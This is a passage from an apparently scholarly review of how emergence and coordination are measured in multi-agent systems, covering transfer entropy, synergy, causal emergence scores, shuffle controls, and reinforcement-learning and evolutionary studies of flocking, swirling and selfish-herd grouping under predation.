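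Mutual information has no direction. Transfer entropy adds one by asking how much X's present action improves a prediction of Y's next action when Y's own present action is already known:

TE(X → Y) = I(X_t ; Y_{t+1} | Y_t)

This prevents Y's own habits, such as swimming straight for long periods, from counting as influence, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. If X sees a predator one step before Y does, X's turn predicts Y's turn even if Y cannot see X.

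Grupen, Lee and Selman (2022), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, studied pursuers that had learned to catch a faster evader without a channel for messages. They used an information measure to estimate how strongly one pursuer's position influences its teammates, and found up to 0.375 bits per time step, compared with at most 0.15 for the other methods they tried. All the pursuers also watch the same evader, so such a score is more convincing with a control for the evader's movements.

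Partial information decomposition goes further and asks how several agents share the information about an outcome Y. For two agents,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Red is redundant information, which either agent provides alone. Un₁ is information that only agent 1 provides, and Un₂ is information that only agent 2 provides. Syn is synergy, which the agents provide only together. The standard example of synergy is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Suppose two predators each choose the left or right side of a rock at random, and catch the prey behind it only if they choose different sides. Knowing one predator's choice leaves the chance of a catch at one half, so that choice alone carries no information about the outcome. The two choices together determine the outcome, so they carry 1 bit of information, all of it synergy.

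In this example, the predators choose independently, so they don't coordinate. The synergy comes from the rule for catching prey. If the predators learned to take opposite sides every time, they would always succeed, the outcome would no longer vary, and the synergy would fall to 0. Synergy about an outcome therefore shows that the outcome depends on a combination of actions, but it doesn't measure how well the agents combine them.

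The size of the synergy also depends on how it is defined. Measuring I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) and I(X₁, X₂; Y) gives three equations for four unknowns, so researchers need a rule to set one of the unknowns. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) work through the AND operation, where the outcome occurs only if both agents act. If each acts half the time, the two together carry 0.81 bits about the outcome and each alone carries 0.31. The common rule then gives a synergy of 0.5 bits. Riedl and Rosas get 0.31 bits because they use a different definition, which counts only what one could disclose about the pair without revealing anything about either agent.

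Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used the common rule as a robustness check and described it as conservative, because it tends to overestimate redundancy. The equations imply the opposite. Rearranged, they give

Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + Red

so overestimating the redundancy makes the synergy larger.

### Comparing the whole with its parts

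The number of terms in the decomposition grows so fast that, according to Riedl and Rosas, calculating all of them is impractical for six or more agents. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, offer a cheaper test. It takes a feature V of the whole group, such as the centre of a flock, and asks whether V predicts its own future better than the members do separately:

Ψ = I(V_t ; V_{t+l}) − Σₖ I(X_{k,t} ; V_{t+l})

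X_{k,t} is the state of member k at time t, and l is the time gap. If Ψ is positive, Rosas and colleagues speak of causal emergence, although with purely observational data "causal" means only that V helps to predict what follows. In one of their examples, the members are random bits whose only regularity is that the number of ones tends to stay even or stay odd. If it does so 90% of the time, knowing whether the number is even now gives 0.53 bits of information about whether it will be even next, while each single bit gives none, so Ψ is 0.53.

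Ψ can be negative even when synergy is present, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every member that has it. If ten agents all copy one another and so all predict V perfectly, Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. If instead half a bit is redundant across all ten agents and another half is synergistic, Ψ is still negative, at 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4 bits. Rosas and colleagues found that the test failed for this reason in their most ordered flock of simulated boids, whose members carried much of the same information.

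Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for the repeated subtraction. Their first correction adds back n − 1 times the information that all n members share, which turns −4 into −4 + 9 × 0.5 = 0.5 in the example above. Further corrections handle information shared by n − 1 members, then n − 2, and so on, and take increasing computing time. The corrected score detected emergence in both simulated and real flocking data. Unlike the original score, it requires a rule for redundancy, and Sas and colleagues chose the common one.

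Ψ can also be positive without any coordination. In one example, ten agents each drift slowly along a line and never interact. Each agent's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its position one step later, and V is the sum of the ten positions. If the positions follow normal distributions, V carries 1.20 bits about its own next value. Each agent contributes a tenth of the variation in V, so it carries only 0.06 bits about that value, and the ten individual amounts add up to 0.61. Ψ is therefore about +0.59 bits. This is synergy in the technical sense, since predicting a sum requires knowing all of its parts, but it doesn't show whether the agents respond to one another.

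Short records cause a further problem because chance patterns look like information. Suppose someone flips two fair coins twice each. In one case out of four, each coin shows one head and one tail, and either coin then seems to predict the other perfectly, which counts as 1 bit. The other cases give 0 bits, so the average estimate is 0.25 bits, although the true value is 0. Riedl notes that this upward bias grows as records get shorter and as the data have more categories. Estimates of synergy between two agents are particularly vulnerable because they rely on combinations of both agents' actions, many of which occur rarely or never in a short record. The bias can raise or lower Ψ, since it also inflates the terms that the formula subtracts.

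To reduce the bias, Riedl sorted each agent's behaviour into only two levels and added half an observation to every category, so that none was empty. He also calculated the same score on shuffled records and subtracted the median result. The shuffled records are just as short, so their scores have much the same bias.

### The argument for decomposition

Riedl and Rosas argue that claims of emergence in AI should rest on this kind of analysis. Researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" for effects inside a single neural network, for teams of agents that outperform one agent, and for people working with AI. Without a shared criterion, they can't compare or refute such claims. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. This criterion is precise enough that a claim of emergence can fail it.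 It also clarifies a trade-off between synergy and redundancy. With synergy, a system can represent more with the same number of members, but it may lose that information when one of them drops out, while redundant information survives.

One objection to the decomposition is that simpler measures, such as mutual information, are easier to calculate and need less data. Riedl and Rosas don't want to replace these measures, but they argue that a simple measure may mix redundancy with synergy, and that the decomposition shows which of the two a result supports. Another objection is that neural circuits, teams of agents and people working with AI have little in common. Riedl and Rosas reply that this can be tested by checking whether predictions carried over from one setting to another succeed.

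They also concede that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome matters, how long the time gap should be, or how to define redundancy. They ask researchers to justify these choices, try alternatives, and test their calculations on known cases such as XOR. Even after these checks, researchers have to intervene to find out what causes the synergy they observe, for example by disabling a part or randomly assigning different instructions.

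The criterion works better for a division of labour than for flocking. In a perfectly aligned flock, each member's heading gives the group's heading, so the information is redundant. By this criterion the common heading would not be emergent, even if nobody had written alignment into the rules or the reward. The ten drifting agents, by contrast, have synergy without interacting. Synergy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agents to be responding to one another, and researchers need separate tests for whether they are.

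### Removing the common cause

The most direct test is to remove the suspected cause. Li and colleagues removed the predators after training, and the prey stayed aligned. This rules out that the prey were aligned only because they were all fleeing the same predators at that moment.

It doesn't establish that the prey were responding to their neighbours. Even without a shared compass preference, they could have relied on their own positions, which they also observe. Their shared network could have learned to send every prey in one part of the square in the same direction, so that nearby prey would align without responding to one another. Researchers could test this by moving the whole group to another part of the square while keeping all relative positions the same. If the prey respond only to one another, their movements should not change.

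If a pattern disappears when the predators are gone, the result is also ambiguous. The prey may have been reacting only to the predators, or they may follow their neighbours only when in danger.

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2025), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, tested foragers without food and then also without the ability to sense one another. The foragers had evolved to collect food from scattered patches, where crowding could simply reflect the location of the food. The researchers placed ten of them in a 200-by-200 area without food, and they still gathered, with a mean nearest-neighbour distance of about 17 units. The researchers then switched off the inputs through which the foragers sense one another, without retraining them, and the mean distance stayed at about 36 units. Ten points placed at random in such a square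 are on average about 37 units from their nearest neighbours, allowing for edge effects, so the foragers without these inputs were no more clustered than chance.

The foragers gathered because they could sense one another. But blinded foragers also stopped travelling and circled near their starting points, so comparing them with sighted foragers can't by itself separate attraction to others from a general tendency to set off when something is in sight. Chaturvedi and colleagues found more direct evidence of attraction when they held one forager in place 50 units ahead of another that was free to move. The free one approached it, except when its food reserves were high.

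### Shuffling the records

When researchers can't rerun a simulation without the suspected cause, they can still rearrange its records and calculate the score again. Each kind of rearrangement breaks one kind of structure and leaves the rest intact:

- **Shuffling identities.** Within each round, the researcher reassigns the actions among the agents at random. The group's total stays the same, but any lasting roles disappear. If the score falls, it matters which agent did what. The agents may still have differed from the start, for instance because of their instructions, without adapting to one another. A flock of interchangeable members could coordinate closely and show no fall.
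- **Shifting records in time.** The researcher moves each agent's record forwards or backwards by a different amount. Each agent keeps its own rhythm, but actions that happened together no longer line up. For the ten drifting agents, Ψ would still be about 0.59 after the shift, which reveals that the original score did not come from coordination. But a predator that startles all the prey at once also makes their turns line up, and the shift destroys that pattern too. A fall in the score can therefore come from a common cause.
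- **Shuffling blocks of time.** Riedl also cut the records into blocks of two rounds and reordered the blocks for all agents together. This keeps what the agents did at the same time but breaks longer sequences, so it tests whether the score depends on how the group's behaviour develops.

Agents can look coordinated because they receive the same feedback, and testing for this needs a different comparison. In Riedl's guessing game, every agent learns after each round whether the group's total was too high or too low, which could make them all adjust in the same direction. Riedl therefore simulated agents that respond to this feedback by a fixed search rule and ignore one another, then removed from the data the behaviour that the simulation predicts. This rules out only the kind of independent behaviour that was simulated, so the real agents could still be ignoring one another and responding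 to the feedback in some other way.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result. In one check, Riedl sorted behaviour into three levels instead of two and tested for synergy between pairs of agents under three prompts. Two of the prompts passed when the test corrected for steady trends over time, but only the third passed when the simulated agents were the baseline. A claim of synergy therefore means little unless the researchers state what comparison they used.

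### Changing what agents observe

Another option is to remove an input and retrain the agents from scratch. Mi, Li and colleagues (*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, 2026) did this with a predator-prey model like that of Li and colleagues, and tested the results with 20 random seeds. The prey still aligned when they could not observe their neighbours' headings, but coordination disappeared when they could not observe relative positions.

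Retraining agents without a certain input shows whether they can learn the behaviour without it, but not that the original agents ignored it, since the retrained ones may have found another way to do the same thing. Switching off an input after training, as Chaturvedi and colleagues did, tests the original policy, but the network may then face observations it never encountered in training. The conclusion also depends on exactly which inputs are removed. Mi and colleagues removed relative positions but do not specify whether these were the positions of neighbours, predators or both. If they included predators' positions, the loss of coordination doesn't show that the prey need to see one another.

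Researchers can also replace an input with a fixed value. In a world with walls, Mi and colleagues made every prey perceive the nearest predator at the prey's own position, which removed all information about the predator's direction. The prey still swirled around the enclosure, so swirling did not require that information. However, bodies in this simulation push each other apart, so the network's training would hardly ever have included a predator at exactly the prey's position.

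Mi and colleagues' main tool is a virtual agent. They freeze the simulation, place a virtual prey at one point, compute what it would observe there, and record how sharply the trained policy would make it turn. They repeat this across the whole space to map the responses. The real agents can't see the virtual one, so it doesn't disturb them.

The maps suggested that the prey might cluster because of where the predators are. The prey's turns changed abruptly along the lines equally far from the two nearest predators, and the prey gathered along these lines. Prey heading for the same line would end up close together even if they ignored one another. The maps alone can't show whether they ignore one another, because the virtual prey observes the real prey as well as the predators. Researchers could separate the two influences by making a second map with the other prey deleted from the virtual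 prey's observations. If the two maps matched, neighbours would have no effect on how prey turn in that situation. But each map covers only one moment and one heading and speed for the virtual prey, so researchers would need many such comparisons before ruling out a response to neighbours in general.

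## Flocks learned from rewards about neighbours

The most direct way to train a flock is to reward agents for moving in parallel. In *Flocking Time and Graph Volume in Nonlinear Cucker-Smale Models with Dynamic Networks* (2026), agents gain 50 points for each unit drop in the variance of their velocities, plus a bonus of 100 once the variance is low enough. Alignment is unsurprising when it is rewarded directly, so experiments that reward agents for having neighbours nearby, and leave open how they should move, are more informative. Some groups trained this way travel in parallel, and others circle.

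### Learning not to lose neighbours

Durve and colleagues penalised an agent whenever the number of neighbours within its range fell. Each agent perceives the angle between its own heading and the average heading of its neighbours, but not where those neighbours are. It moves at constant speed and controls only how far it turns, within a limit. It therefore has to learn, for each angle, which turn loses the fewest neighbours.

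A single learner placed among "teachers", agents programmed to flock, learned to follow them. This is the easier case, because the teachers' rule stays fixed while the learner practises, and an agent can only stay with a travelling group by going the same way. Without teachers, all the agents had to learn at once and there was no flock to join at the start, but the group still learned to flock. In both cases the learners came to turn towards the average heading of their neighbours.

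Some geometry shows why this works. If two agents move at the same speed v and their headings differ by an angle φ, their positions relative to each other change at a speed of

2v sin(φ/2)

When two agents move at speed v with headings 60° apart, their relative speed is also v, so agents that start side by side can lose each other within a few steps. At 10° their relative speed is only 0.17v, and they stay in range almost six times as long. If their headings are parallel, the distance between them doesn't change.

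The result applies to agents that perceive only headings. An agent that also knew where its neighbours were could steer towards them and might not need to align with them. Durve and colleagues' experiments do not rule this out.

### Staying close without crowding

Brambati and colleagues gave agents both options, in a plane without walls or wrap-around edges. Each point in the plane belongs to the Voronoi cell of the nearest agent, and two agents are neighbours if their cells share a border. An agent therefore has neighbours on every side where there are other agents, however far away they are.

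At each step, an agent's new heading is the direction of

(1 − β)V + βR + noise

V is the average heading of the agent's neighbours and R is the direction towards their centre, both as arrows of length 1. The agent chooses only β. At β = 0 it matches its neighbours' average heading, and at β = 1 it steers towards their centre. It bases this choice only on d, its mean distance to its neighbours.

The cost of being at distance d is

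L(d) = 1/d − 2/√d

L is lowest at d = 1, where it equals −1. It rises to −0.75 at d = 4 and to 0 at d = 0.25, and grows without limit as d approaches 0. After each step, the agent's reward is the decrease in L, which is negative if L has increased. Drifting from a distance of 1 to 4 therefore gives a total reward of −0.25, while crowding in from 1 to 0.25 gives −1. The formula does not include headings.

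The policy is a table of 20 distance ranges by 11 values of β. After each step, the program moves the entry for the chosen β towards the cost the agent has just incurred. The update has no term for later costs, so the agents learn only from what happens one step ahead. Brambati and colleagues trained some groups with one shared table and others with a separate table for each agent.

With 100 agents, training with a shared table and training with separate tables both produced a compact flock with a polarisation of about 0.95, compared with about 0.09 for random headings. With 1,600 agents, the shared table still gave about 0.94, and the flock's width grew with the square root of the number of agents, so its density stayed the same. Separate tables gave only about 0.84, and the flock partly lost cohesion. In a large group, some learners don't experience enough of the possible distances to learn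 a good policy in the available time. Exploring more in late training improved cohesion.

The learned policy changes with distance. When its neighbours are on average less than about 2 units away, an agent aligns almost completely. Further out, it mixes alignment with attraction. The switch occurs close to d = 16/9, where the cost rises most steeply with distance. Couzin and colleagues had written similar zones into their model by hand.

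Brambati and colleagues then altered the trained policy to find out which parts of it mattered:

- Beyond the switching distance, different training runs settled on different mixtures. When the researchers replaced β there with a random number at every step, the flock held together just as well. Some attraction is necessary at long range, but the amount hardly matters.
- At distances below 0.2, which is the length of one step, the agents learned to steer straight at their neighbours. This looks perverse, but at that range an agent overshoots and comes out on the other side, further away than before. Agents made to align there instead still flocked.
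- When the cost depended on the area of an agent's Voronoi cell instead of its distance to neighbours, the agents learned similar policies and also flocked.

Agents learned to flock only when the penalty for crowding was large enough, though it did not have to be infinite at zero distance. Replacing L(d) with L(d + 1) moves the minimum to d = 0, so that agents are penalised for being far apart but never for being too close. Agents trained this way chose attraction nearly all the time and formed a disordered swarm. Smaller shifts, up to about 0.6, still produced flocks. Brambati and colleagues suggest that some species flock and others swarm because collisions matter more to those that flock.

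This comparison is strong evidence because only the penalty changed. But the agents had no way to turn away from a neighbour. When attraction was penalised because of crowding, their only other choice was alignment, with noise slowly spreading them out. Agents that could also choose repulsion might have kept their distance without ever flying in parallel.

*EvoFlock* (Reynolds, 2026) reached a similar result by simulated evolution. Reynolds, who created the original boids, took a hand-written flocking model with 15 adjustable numbers and used evolution to set them. A set of numbers scores well if each boid keeps its nearest neighbour between two and four body diameters away, flies at about 20 metres per second, and avoids obstacles. Typical tests ran 200 boids for 500 steps. The boids flew in parallel although the score did not reward alignment, and Reynolds concludes that correct spacing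 appears to cause it. However, one of the 15 numbers sets how strongly a boid aligns with its neighbours, so evolution only had to strengthen a behaviour already in the model. Fixing that number at zero and evolving the rest would show whether good spacing requires alignment.

### When alignment is the best policy

The policies that agents learn in experiments may not be the best possible. Borra, Cencini and Celani (2021), in *Optimal collision avoidance in swarms of active Brownian particles*, calculated the best policy for a simplified case. Their agents move at constant speed while noise continually disturbs their headings. Agents can correct their headings, but they incur a penalty that grows with the square of the turning rate. When two agents meet, they also incur a penalty proportional to 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their headings, so the penalty is largest for a head-on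 collision and zero for agents moving in the same direction.

Whether alignment is worth its price depends on a single number:

h = gδ / (αD²)

Here g is the weight given to collisions, δ the density of the group, α the penalty for turning and D the strength of the noise. If h is below 2, the best policy is not to steer, and the headings stay random. Above 2, polarisation rises from zero, and for large h it is approximately 1 − 1/(2√h), or 0.95 at h = 100. Dense groups with heavily weighted collisions should therefore align, but sparse or very noisy groups should not.

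Borra and colleagues also compared the best policy with a version of the Vicsek rule, which physicists had adopted for its simplicity. In this version, an agent turns in proportion to the sine of its deviation from the average heading. When the strength of the turn was well chosen, the rule's total cost was never more than about 1.4% above the optimum.

The calculation has limits. It assumes that agents are spread evenly and respond to the average heading of the whole group, so they can't dodge one another individually. It also minimises the group's total cost, whereas most of the learning agents here minimise their own. Its collision cost already depends on the angle between headings. Adding or removing a fixed cost per contact doesn't change the optimal steering in this model, so penalising collisions gives the same best policy as directly rewarding agents for being parallel when they meet.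 This criticism applies less to Brambati and colleagues' cost because it depends only on distances.

### Groups that circle

Rewarding agents for being close to others without touching can also produce a different pattern. In *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals*, Monter, Heuthe and colleagues (2023) trained groups of 100 agents to keep their Voronoi cells small. Biologists use the area of an animal's Voronoi cell to measure its exposure to predators. The reward falls steadily from 1 for a cell no bigger than the agent's own body to 0 for a cell as large as a circle with a radius of ten body diameters. An agent also receives a separate penalty when its nearest neighbour is too close.

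Each agent sees only the half of the world in front of it, divided into five sectors, and perceives how crowded each sector is. Near neighbours count for more than distant ones and can block its view. It doesn't perceive its neighbours' headings. At each step it moves straight ahead, turns left, turns right or stands still. All the agents share one network, which needed about 30 training episodes, or 9 million individual actions.

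The agents gathered into a compact group, which then began to rotate. When the penalty for closeness began at about one body diameter, the group formed a single vortex with a rotation of about 0.6. When it began at 1.5 diameters, several small vortices formed and moved around, and overall rotation was only about 0.1, not far above the 0.06 expected by chance. Monter and colleagues attribute the rotation to two opposing pressures. Agents at the edge have large cells and gain by moving inwards, but the penalty stops them from pushing into the middle. They settle at a preferred distance from their neighbours, and since they keep moving, the group turns.

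Each agent moved between the centre and the edge of the group, and after about 500 time steps the agents' average exposure was nearly equal. Monter and colleagues call this striking in a group of selfish individuals. The equal averages are less surprising given that the agents mix, because they all follow the same policy and none has a lasting advantage. The mixing itself is more interesting, because groups in earlier simulations with hand-written rules usually froze once the agents had packed together. In this simulation, an agent's cell depends on where its neighbours go, so even an agent in a good position has to keep responding.

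In *Why animals swirl and how they group*, Nuzhin, Panov and Brilliantov (2021) offer a rival account, that swirling is a form of escort. They began with one follower that learns to stay within a set range of distances from a moving leader, then replaced the leader with the centre of the group. An agent is rewarded while it is near enough to the centre or approaching it from further out, and penalised if another agent enters the "comfort zone" around it. It can push itself in any direction, up to a maximum force. Each agent then escorts the centre while keeping clear of the others, and the group starts to swirl.

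Nuzhin and colleagues propose that swirling protects a swarm from being carried off, for instance by wind. In their tests, an outside force displaced a swirling group up to 100 times less than an untrained one. But the untrained agents hadn't learned to stay together either, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of swirling. A better comparison would be a group trained to stay together without swirling.

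The two accounts differ mainly in what an agent must know. An escort must know whether it is within the right distance of the group's centre, which depends on the whole group. Monter and colleagues' agents perceive only crowding in front of them and still swirl, so agents don't need to know where the centre is. In Nuzhin and colleagues' model, groups much wider than the agents' range of perception moved chaotically, and in somewhat smaller groups only some of the agents swirled. Nuzhin and colleagues suggest that very large groups may need a restricted field of view to swirl, like that of Monter and colleagues' agents. The accounts are compatible if swirling needs only an inward pull, a reason to keep apart and continued motion. This is consistent with a fish model described in *Reinforcement Learning for Active Matter* (2025), in which a reward for being near neighbours and avoiding collisions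 produced circling groups, some with a full centre and some with a hollow one.

It remains unclear why Brambati and colleagues' agents flew in parallel under similar pressures. The reason may be that they could choose alignment directly, while Monter and colleagues' agents could not even perceive a neighbour's heading. The use of cell area does not explain the difference, since Brambati and colleagues' agents flocked with that penalty too. The studies also differed in the agents' speed and the weight of future rewards, so only an experiment that changes one feature at a time could identify the cause.

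### Keeping options open

An agent's aim can depend on its neighbours even when it isn't defined in terms of them. In Charlesworth and Turner (2019), *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, agents try to keep as many different future views as possible available to them. An agent sees the others as filled or empty patches on a ring of 40 sensors. It can continue straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn 15° to either side. For each of these five moves, a program works out the views the agent could have over a horizon of four steps, assuming the others continue straight ahead, and counts the distinct ones. The agent takes the move with the highest count.

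Groups of 50 such agents stayed together and moved with a polarisation of about 0.98. Nearby neighbours help because a small move then changes an agent's view a great deal, while an agent far from the group sees much the same whatever it does. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023) replaced the count with the entropy of future views, which measures how varied they are, and also obtained compact, aligned groups.

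These agents recalculate their options at every step rather than learning by trial and error, although Charlesworth and Turner later trained a neural network to imitate the results. The design also helps the flock by excluding from the count any view that would follow a predicted collision, which in effect penalises collisions. Starting conditions matter too. If the agents start far apart or with very different headings, the group breaks up into smaller ones. The agents therefore maintain alignment more reliably than they reach it.

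Empowerment is a related idea from information theory. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent will later observe:

E = max I(U; Y)

U is a sequence of actions, Y is the later observation, and I is mutual information. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. If an agent has four possible sequences and each leads to a different observation, its empowerment is 2 bits. If noise makes the four results look like only two, empowerment falls to 1 bit. If all four sequences lead to the same observation, empowerment is 0.

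*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extended this to groups by treating other agents' actions as noise. The best way for one agent to vary its actions then depends on how the others vary theirs. The program adjusts each agent's variation in turn until no agent can gain by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium). Each agent then takes the action that most increases its own empowerment. As with Charlesworth and Turner's agents, the program calculates these actions without training a policy.

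In Shah and colleagues' flock, 125 agents follow the Vicsek rule, but each can also adjust how fast it turns. Empowerment here measures how much an agent's actions can influence its own later heading. Under the Vicsek rule alone, the flock becomes almost perfectly aligned and average empowerment falls, because the pull of the neighbours cancels out whatever an agent does. When the agents seek empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Polarisation stays near 0, although Shah and colleagues expect neighbours within a stream to be nearly parallel. The agents keep some control over their headings by resisting the pull to align.

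In another test with 100 agents, all but one tried to increase the empowerment of a chosen "leader". The others aligned with one another, and the leader moved against their direction. The others gave up their own freedom of direction, which made it easier for the leader to differ from the group.

Two versions of the broad aim of keeping options open therefore lead to opposite results, with a polarisation of 0.98 in one model and nearly 0 in the other. The models define options differently. Charlesworth and Turner's agents act to keep varied views of their neighbours available, which requires staying near them, whereas Shah and colleagues' agents act to keep control over their own headings, which nearby agents reduce. The models also differ in their physics, and only Shah and colleagues' model has a built-in alignment rule, so the definition of an option may not fully explain the difference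 in polarisation.

### How much the designer supplied

A common objection to such work is that the designer has partly built the result into the reward. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues make a strong version of this objection, arguing that earlier studies typically reward agents for matching their neighbours' velocities, so flocking is part of the objective. They wrongly cite Durve and colleagues as an example. In that study, an agent that kept its neighbours without aligning with them would have done equally well.

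A better version of the objection looks beyond the reward, at what the agents could perceive and choose:

| Study | What agents perceive | What learning or evolution sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durve and colleagues | Neighbours' average heading | Size of each turn | Parallel motion |
| Brambati and colleagues | Mean distance to neighbours; the movement rule also uses their headings | Balance of alignment and attraction | Parallel motion |
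| Reynolds, *EvoFlock* | Nearest seven boids and obstacles | Strength of built-in responses, including alignment | Parallel motion |
| Monter and colleagues | Crowding in five sectors ahead | Moving ahead, turning or standing still | Circling |
| Nuzhin and colleagues | Headings of the nearest neighbour and the group; nearness to both | Direction and strength of a push | Circling |

All three studies that produced parallel motion gave agents their neighbours' headings, and two of them included alignment as a ready-made option. Durve and colleagues' agents had to discover alignment, but they could hardly have discovered attraction, because they had only headings to go on. The designers clearly made alignment easy to find.

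Agents did not always learn to align, even when alignment was easy to find. Nuzhin and colleagues' agents perceived their neighbours' headings but circled. Brambati and colleagues' agents could align at any time, but did so only when crowding was penalised heavily enough, and otherwise formed a swarm. Durve and colleagues' agents learned to turn towards the average heading, though they could have turned away from it as easily. None of these agents were rewarded for being parallel, so the alignment they learned was a way to keep their neighbours at a suitable distance.

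## Herds learned under attack by predators

Rewarding agents for keeping neighbours does not explain why an animal would value neighbours. One common answer in biology is that groups protect their members from predators. If agents are penalised only for being caught, they should learn to group when being in a group makes capture less likely, which depends largely on how the predator attacks.

### How a group can protect its members

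The dilution effect is the drop in each animal's risk from being in a group, because a predator takes only some of the group's members. If a predator takes one animal per attack, each member of a group of 20 has a 1 in 20 chance of being the victim. The benefit shrinks if large groups attract more attacks. If a group of 20 attracts four times as many attacks as a lone animal, each member's risk is 4/20, or one fifth, of the lone animal's.

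The confusion effect is the drop in a predator's success when many prey make it hard to single one out. If the predator in this example fails in half its attacks on the group but never against a lone animal, each member's risk halves from one fifth to one tenth. Confusion reduces deaths per attack, whereas dilution only spreads the same deaths over more animals. *Predator confusion is sufficient to evolve swarming behavior* (Olson, Hintze and colleagues, 2012) cites a review in which predators appeared to become confused in 16 of 25 systems with swarming prey.

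The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1971 that a group can form even if it saves no lives. He imagined frogs sitting around the rim of a pond, where a snake may surface at any point and eat the nearest frog. Each frog's domain of danger is the part of the rim that is nearer to it than to any other frog. It extends halfway to the next frog on either side. On a rim 12 metres long, with frogs at 0, 2 and 10 metres, the third frog can improve its position by jumping between the other two:

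| Frog | Position before | Domain before | Position after | Domain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Third | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 | | 12 |

The jump cuts the third frog's chance of being eaten from 5/12 to 1/12 and leaves the other two with a chance of 5.5/12 each. The first frog can then jump to 1.5 metres, where its domain is 0.5, and the jumping continues. The frogs crowd together, but their average risk stays at one third because the snake still eats one frog. Hamilton called such a group a selfish herd.

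On a flat surface, the domain of danger is the agent's Voronoi cell. Its area measures risk only if the predator is equally likely to appear anywhere. *A selfish herd with a target* (Zhou, Algar and Stemler, 2024) points out that Hamilton's argument also assumes that the prey don't know where the predator is. *Selfish herd effects in aggregated caterpillars and their interaction with warning signals* notes that animals at the edge face a further danger because predators may attack whatever is nearest. *Both prey and predator features predict the individual predation risk and survival* reports that predators of real fish more often targeted those with larger domains of danger or poorer alignment with their neighbours.

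Monter and colleagues included the size of this cell in the reward, so their agents didn't have to discover that staying near others was safer. The following experiments reward survival instead, but in several of them the predator's design gives groups an advantage.

### Evolving prey against a confused predator

In the confusion study, Olson and colleagues evolved predators and prey against each other for 1,200 generations and repeated the experiment 180 times. In each trial, one predator hunted 50 prey for 2,000 time steps in a walled square 512 units wide. Every agent saw the half of the world in front of it through 12 on-off sensors, each covering 15°. A network of probabilistic logic gates, with some memory, controlled each agent's movements. The predator moved three times as fast as the prey but turned less sharply.

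The predator could attack once every 10 steps, and its chance of success was

P = 1/A

where A is the number of prey it could see within 30 units of its target, including the target itself. It always caught a prey that it saw alone. Against a prey with four visible companions it needed five attempts on average, which took at least 40 steps from the first to the last. In a comparison without confusion, every attack succeeded.

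The prey formed cohesive groups in 70% of the runs with predator confusion and in none of the runs without it. On average, a prey had 12.5 others within 30 units with confusion and 0.7 without it. About 35 of the 50 prey survived the trial with confusion, compared with 26 without it, even though grouped prey attracted more attacks.

The prey in the comparison did not group. Their mean nearest-neighbour distance was 46.7 units, roughly what random scatter would give as the number of prey fell from 50 to 26. The paper describes them as dispersing as far as possible, but this distance does not show that they actively avoided one another.

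The experiment shows that grouping can evolve as a response to the confusion effect, if that effect occurs. It can't show that the effect occurs, because the formula for P assumes it. All 50 prey in a trial were copies of one genome, and selection acted on their combined survival. Olson and colleagues chose this design to exclude the selfish herd, since a prey that pushed a neighbour into danger would gain nothing for its genome.

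In the final generation, the evolved networks made the prey ignore the predator and react only to other prey. Some followed the one directly ahead and formed long columns, while others circled their nearest neighbour and formed tight clusters. The paper's results section reports that the prey ignored the predator in all experiments, but its discussion limits this to "most" strategies. Either way, many of these groups formed because the prey followed one another, not because they fled from a predator in the same direction.

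The predators evolved an equally simple method. They used only their two central sensors, turned until a prey appeared there, and then chased it. This led them to prey at the edge of a group, where fewer neighbours were in view and an attack was more likely to succeed.

When Olson and colleagues narrowed the predator's field of view to 60° or less, the prey no longer evolved groups, because the predator saw few of its target's neighbours during an attack. At 120°, a prey again had about 6 others nearby. They suggest that swarming prey could therefore favour predators with narrow, forward-looking vision, but they set the viewing angles by hand, so the predator's field of view did not evolve in their simulation.

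### How the predator attacks

Olson, Knoester and Adami (2018), in *Evolution of swarming behavior is shaped by how predators attack*, tested the selfish herd hypothesis. Each of their 250 prey had its own genome, and its fitness was how long it survived. The prey moved on a wrap-around square for 1,000 steps. After the first 250 steps, the program killed one prey every 4 steps until about a quarter remained. The number of deaths was fixed, so a prey could live longer only if others died first, as in Hamilton's pond.

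The program chose the victims in different ways, with 100 runs for each:

| Attack | Prey that dies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Prey disperse |
| Random | The one nearest a random point | Cohesive groups, but only after more than 5,000 generations |
| Random walk | The one nearest a point within 50 units of the last attack | Cohesive groups in under 1,000 generations |
| From outside | The one nearest a random point on the edge of the visible map | Cohesive groups in under 1,000 generations |

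Random attacks, the closest to Hamilton's assumption, favoured grouping least. The result supports his idea that selfish prey can form a herd, but it also shows that the speed of the process depends heavily on where the predator strikes.

Grouping can make prey more vulnerable to some attacks. Blue whales lunge into the densest part of a krill swarm. To imitate this, Olson and colleagues added attacks that killed the prey in the most crowded spot and all prey within 30 units of it. They combined these with attacks from outside that killed one prey every 10 steps. The prey grouped less tightly when the mass attacks came every 250 steps, and did not group at all when they came every 25 steps. Krill may still swarm because other predators, such as crabeater seals, attack from outside more often.

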